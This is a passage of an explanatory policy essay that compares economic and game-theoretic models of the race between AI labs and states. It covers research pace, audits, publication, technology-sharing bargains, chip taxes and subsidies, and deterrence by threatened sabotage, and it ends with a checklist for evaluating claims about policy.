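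The common rule maximises the labs' joint payoff, so it leaves out the effects on customers and everyone else a catastrophe would harm. A rule that included those effects could be stricter or looser, depending on how much these people gain from having advanced AI sooner.

### Six remedies in the same model

| Remedy | Research share after labs adjust | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 75% |
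| Safety research becomes 25 percent more productive | 61% | 66% |
| One lab adopts the common rule's pace alone | 35% at the other two | 57% |
| Every lab spends 25 percent of its computing power on safety | 75% | 54% |
| Two labs instead of three | 11% | 53% |
| A head start helps half as much | 8% | 49% |
| Every lab publishes its capability findings at once | 0.06% | 6% |

When one lab slows down alone, it achieves only about 27 percent of what the same pace would achieve as a rule for all three labs. The other two labs do slow down, but even the direction of their response depends on the assumed size of the prize. Rivals respond to a small restraint by slowing down a little if the prize is worth more than three times the business that each lab keeps anyway, and by speeding up if it is worth less. The model sets the prize at exactly three times, where a small restraint has no effect on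 rivals. Any prediction from this model about how OpenAI would respond to a pause at Anthropic therefore depends mostly on that assumption.

Having fewer labs lowers the hurdle because each lab bears a larger share of the total hazard and has fewer rivals to take the prize from. The hurdle is 5.0 percent a month with two labs, 8.3 percent with three and 10.6 percent with four. With four, labs put all the computing power they can into capability research. However, each lab in the model has its own computing power, so going from three labs to two also removes the third lab's chips. The result therefore does not describe a merger, in which those chips would stay in use.

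Publication works so well in the model because it removes both forces. If every lab immediately publishes what it learns about capabilities, no lab can get ahead. Each lab's research then also changes the danger and the arrival date for all labs in the same proportion, so no lab has a reason to ignore part of the hazard. Gan acknowledges that real releases come late, that labs would keep some research private, and that foreign rivals would read the findings too. The model also leaves out misuse, which is the main drawback of publication, and any remedy will look good in a model that omits its main drawback. The catastrophe in the model comes from AI that pursues goals its developers did not intend, so publication cannot help a terrorist there.

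In the model, making safety research 25 percent more productive lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 63 percent if labs keep their speed. But safer technology makes speed less dangerous, so labs raise their research share from 50 to 61 percent, and the chance of catastrophe ends up at 66 percent. Their extra speed cancels about a quarter of the improvement.

Gan concludes that the White House Accord, whose voluntary commitments concern controls and audits, will not slow the race. This follows from how the model works, because the accord leaves each lab free to choose its research share and the model has speed depend only on those shares. The model has no auditor who might refuse to approve a release, and no government that might act on an audit. OpenAI's pause in August 2026 followed its own assessment of a coming AI model, and audits could lead to similar decisions. Gan's model is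 more informative about how much audits could achieve if they only led labs to do more safety work. If audits raised every lab's safety share from 5 to 25 percent, the chance of catastrophe would still be 54 percent, compared with 4 percent for the same safety share under a common rule.

In the model, halving the advantage of a head start reduces the risk almost as much as a common rule limited to a year's delay. This suggests looking for policies that make a lead less permanent, such as making it easier for customers to switch to a product released later. The model does not show how much such a policy would weaken the contest.

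A common rule also raises a legal problem, because competitors who agree on how fast to develop may break competition law. A government would have to distinguish an agreement on pace from one on prices or output.

### How far to trust the numbers

The 75 percent chance of catastrophe and the 18 months come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, not from the model. Gan also assumes that racing labs spend half of their computing power on capability research, and then chooses the strength of the contest that makes this an equilibrium. At that speed a month of delay is worth 8.3 percent. Discounting and the externality account for only 0.75 percentage points of this, so the contest must account for the other 7.5. Because this number is a remainder, it would also include any other reason for haste that the model omits, such as investors' impatience or fear of China.

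How much of the risk comes from the contest depends on which force the modeller removes first. Removing the contest first lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 12 percent, which closes 91 percent of the gap between racing and the common rule. Removing the externality first lowers it to 33 percent, and removing the contest afterwards closes only 39 percent of the same gap. The order matters because the two forces multiply each other. A lab gains 2.5 percent from better odds for each month it saves, but because it ignores two thirds of the hazard, this gain has the same effect as 7.5 percent would if the lab counted the whole hazard. The average of the two shares is 65 percent, which is convenient but no more correct than either.

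If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25 percent, the common rule still cuts the risk to about 4 percent, but the contest explains either 69 or 20 percent of the gap, depending on whether the contest or the externality is removed first. Removing only the externality would slow labs more than removing only the contest, whereas the opposite is true in the 75 percent case. Someone who believes the 25 percent figure therefore has more reason to make labs bear the harm they cause and less reason to concentrate on the prize.

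For some settings, the model has no solution of the required kind. If the takeoff period at full speed is shorter than about 13 months, no contest of any strength makes a 50 percent research share an equilibrium. With a nine-month period, if two labs choose 50 percent, the third gains by either nearly stopping its capability research or going as fast as it can. Such short periods are plausible, since the medians in the AI Futures Project's published forecasts range from 9 to 18 months. There is also no solution if the chance of catastrophe at full speed is below about 12 percent. Median estimates in surveys of AI researchers are 5 to 10 percent, although those are not estimates for a full-speed takeoff.

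The race can continue even when the fit fails. If the contest keeps its original strength and the takeoff period is 9 or 12 months, labs race at the highest speed available to them. The common rule still reduces the risk from nearly 80 percent to 10 percent or less.

The case for delay depends most on how much protection safety research provides. If it provided none, delay would only prolong exposure to risk, and labs would not slow down, whether they were racing or following a common rule. Gan derives the amount of protection from another AI Futures Project judgement, that strict government regulation would cut the risk from 75 to 40 percent, and treats the regulation as equivalent to a 12-month pause.

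Finally, each lab in this model chooses its speed only once, so no lab can threaten to resume racing if another breaks a pledge. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, that threat can make pacing stable if hidden capabilities do not delay the response for too long. The finding that a voluntary pledge would not hold therefore applies only to labs that cannot monitor each other and respond.

### Sharing technology in return for restraint

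In the preliminary draft *The IAEA Solution*, Stafford and Trager (2022) study a bargain between two states. The laggard stops its own research, and each time the leader makes a discovery, it gives the laggard an older one. The gap between them stays constant, and the leader is certain to reach the decisive technology first. If either side breaks the deal, both go back to racing. The bargain also reduces accidents, because only the leader tries out new technology, and the laggard receives what has already worked.

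A deal often requires a lead that is neither too small nor too large. In one example, both states accept if the leader is exactly two discoveries ahead. With a lead of one, the laggard would rather race, and with a lead of three or more, the leader has so little to fear that it won't share its discoveries. If coming second is much less harmful to the loser, the leader refuses whatever the size of its lead, so higher stakes can make this kind of cooperation easier.

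Paying the laggard to stay out of the race can fail, though it seems simpler than sharing technology. The laggard falls further behind while it waits, and eventually the leader has no reason to keep paying. The laggard expects this and would resume racing before that point. The leader expects that too, so they never make a deal. Shared technology keeps the laggard strong enough to return to the race, which gives the leader a continuing reason to honour the agreement. Some sharing agreements hold even if the leader cannot see whether the laggard is doing secret research. In other cases, the laggard would benefit from secret research, so the leader never agrees to share.

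This remedy follows the example of the 1968 Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which most states agreed not to acquire nuclear weapons and gained a right to civilian nuclear technology. The first American and Soviet drafts concentrated on banning the spread of weapons. States without nuclear weapons objected to a permanent division between those that had them and those that did not, and the final treaty included articles on sharing peaceful nuclear technology.

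The main objection is that shared knowledge may help the laggard build what it promised not to. Stafford and Trager cite evidence that states receiving civilian nuclear assistance are more likely to seek and acquire nuclear weapons, though one of the same studies finds that joining the treaty makes a weapons programme less likely. Ordinary AI research is also harder to separate from research towards a decisive system than civilian nuclear technology is from military nuclear technology. Nobody knows how to count discoveries in AI, so a government could not tell whether its lead was in the range where a bargain works.

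### Changing the price of computing power

Governments can affect what developers pay for chips through taxes and subsidies. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, ask when a higher price makes developers safer. Each developer divides its computing power between performance, *p*, and safety, *s*, where *s* is the odds that it does not cause a disaster:

*p* = *B X*ₚ^β and *s* = *A X*ₛ^α *p*^(−θ)

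*X*ₚ and *X*ₛ are the amounts of computing power used for performance and safety, and *A* and *B* are productivities. The exponents α and β measure how strongly safety and performance respond to computing power, and θ measures how much harder a system is to make safe as its performance rises. Doubling both amounts of computing power multiplies *s* by 2^(α − θβ).

Suppose α = β = 0.5 and the odds of safety are 4 to 1, which is an 80 percent chance. If θ = 1.5, doubling all computing power cuts the odds to about 3.4 to 1, or 77 percent. If θ = 0.5, the odds rise to about 4.8 to 1, or 83 percent. For identical developers, making computing power more expensive makes the outcome safer only when θ is greater than α/β, which is 1 here. A tax on chips would therefore reduce the danger in the first example and increase it in the second.

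Subsidising one developer can also either raise or lower the risk of disaster. A very large subsidy makes the favoured developer so strong that its rivals can hardly compete, which leaves it free to concentrate on safety. A moderate subsidy can increase the risk. Helping the developer that is more worried about a disaster often backfires, because its less cautious rival cuts safety to keep up. Subsidising the less cautious developer can be safer, since the cautious one will not cut safety as much in response. The effect of a subsidy may also depend on whether only the winner can cause a disaster or every developer can.

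The main objection is that the direction of the effect depends on θ, α and β, and nobody has measured all three for advanced AI. Jensen and colleagues checked their claims by solving the model for a finite set of parameter values, so exceptions could exist between those values. The finding about very large subsidies holds only if better performance has no value except for winning, which is hard to believe of a company with paying customers.

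### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, propose a form of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. A state that wanted to dominate others through superintelligence would hold back because it would expect rivals to sabotage its project. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, argue that states will make such threats anyway, because none could trust a rival with that much power. They want to make this deterrence more stable through agreed warnings, gradual escalation and inspections.

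The logic of nuclear deterrence does not automatically apply to AI. In a nuclear standoff, waiting avoids war, so a more destructive war makes a first strike less attractive. In the race modelled in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, waiting gives no protection, because the rival deploys instead. With the numbers from the earlier example, a player deploys if the technology is worth more than 10. If waiting were as safe as in a nuclear standoff, the threshold would be 110. A credible threat of sabotage could make waiting that safe, since a state that held back would know that its rival could not finish either.

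The threat of sabotage may not stop a determined state. In *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) object that a state loses about as much by giving up its project as by having rivals destroy it. Suppose success is worth 100, stopping is worth nothing, and trying takes resources worth 20. The state then goes ahead unless the chance of sabotage is above 80 percent. If trying takes no extra resources, only certain sabotage removes the incentive. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threat is useful even when it fails to deter, because the state has to spend resources on protection and may choose less dangerous methods.

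A more serious problem is that states have to see how far their rivals have got. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that this is harder to do reliably than the proposal allows. A state that based sabotage on estimates like those behind the missile gap could have attacked a programme that barely existed. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest treating fully autonomous AI research as a line that states must not cross. But the share of Anthropic's research that runs without close supervision has risen gradually, so a rival would have to decide what percentage justified an attack and then find a way to measure it.

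Hendrycks and Khoja accept that poor visibility is dangerous, but attribute the danger to the race itself and recommend verification to reduce it. To be stable, deterrence would then need much of the same verification as an agreement to slow down. The deterrent threat could still help by giving states a reason to accept inspectors.

Better security could make the threat more dangerous, because if states protect their projects against covert sabotage, their rivals are left with only military attack. *Against racing to AGI* describes this situation as dangerously unstable. Yet companies have good reasons to improve security, including preventing theft. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) models the United States and China and finds that both choose sabotage in a single round, although cooperation would bring more growth. The possibility of pre-emptive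 strikes makes this worse, while shared catastrophic risks may make cooperation possible. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr prefers an approach based on mutual restraint, assurance and resilience.

### A checklist for policy claims

A reader who meets a claim of the form "a model shows that this policy works" can ask:

1. What happens in the model without the policy, and did the modeller measure that or assume it?
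2. Which force does the policy change? If the model has no way for the policy to act, a finding of "no effect" means little.
3. Can rivals respond, and would a different assumption reverse their response?
4. Which number would change the recommendation, and has anyone measured it?
5. Does the model include the policy's main cost, such as misuse of published research or an attack based on a false alarm?
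6. Whose gains and losses does "better" include?
7. If the claim blames one cause for a percentage of the risk, what is the percentage when the modeller removes the causes in another order?
8. For which plausible settings does the model have no solution, or several?
9. What would each party have to know about the others for the policy to work, and how soon?
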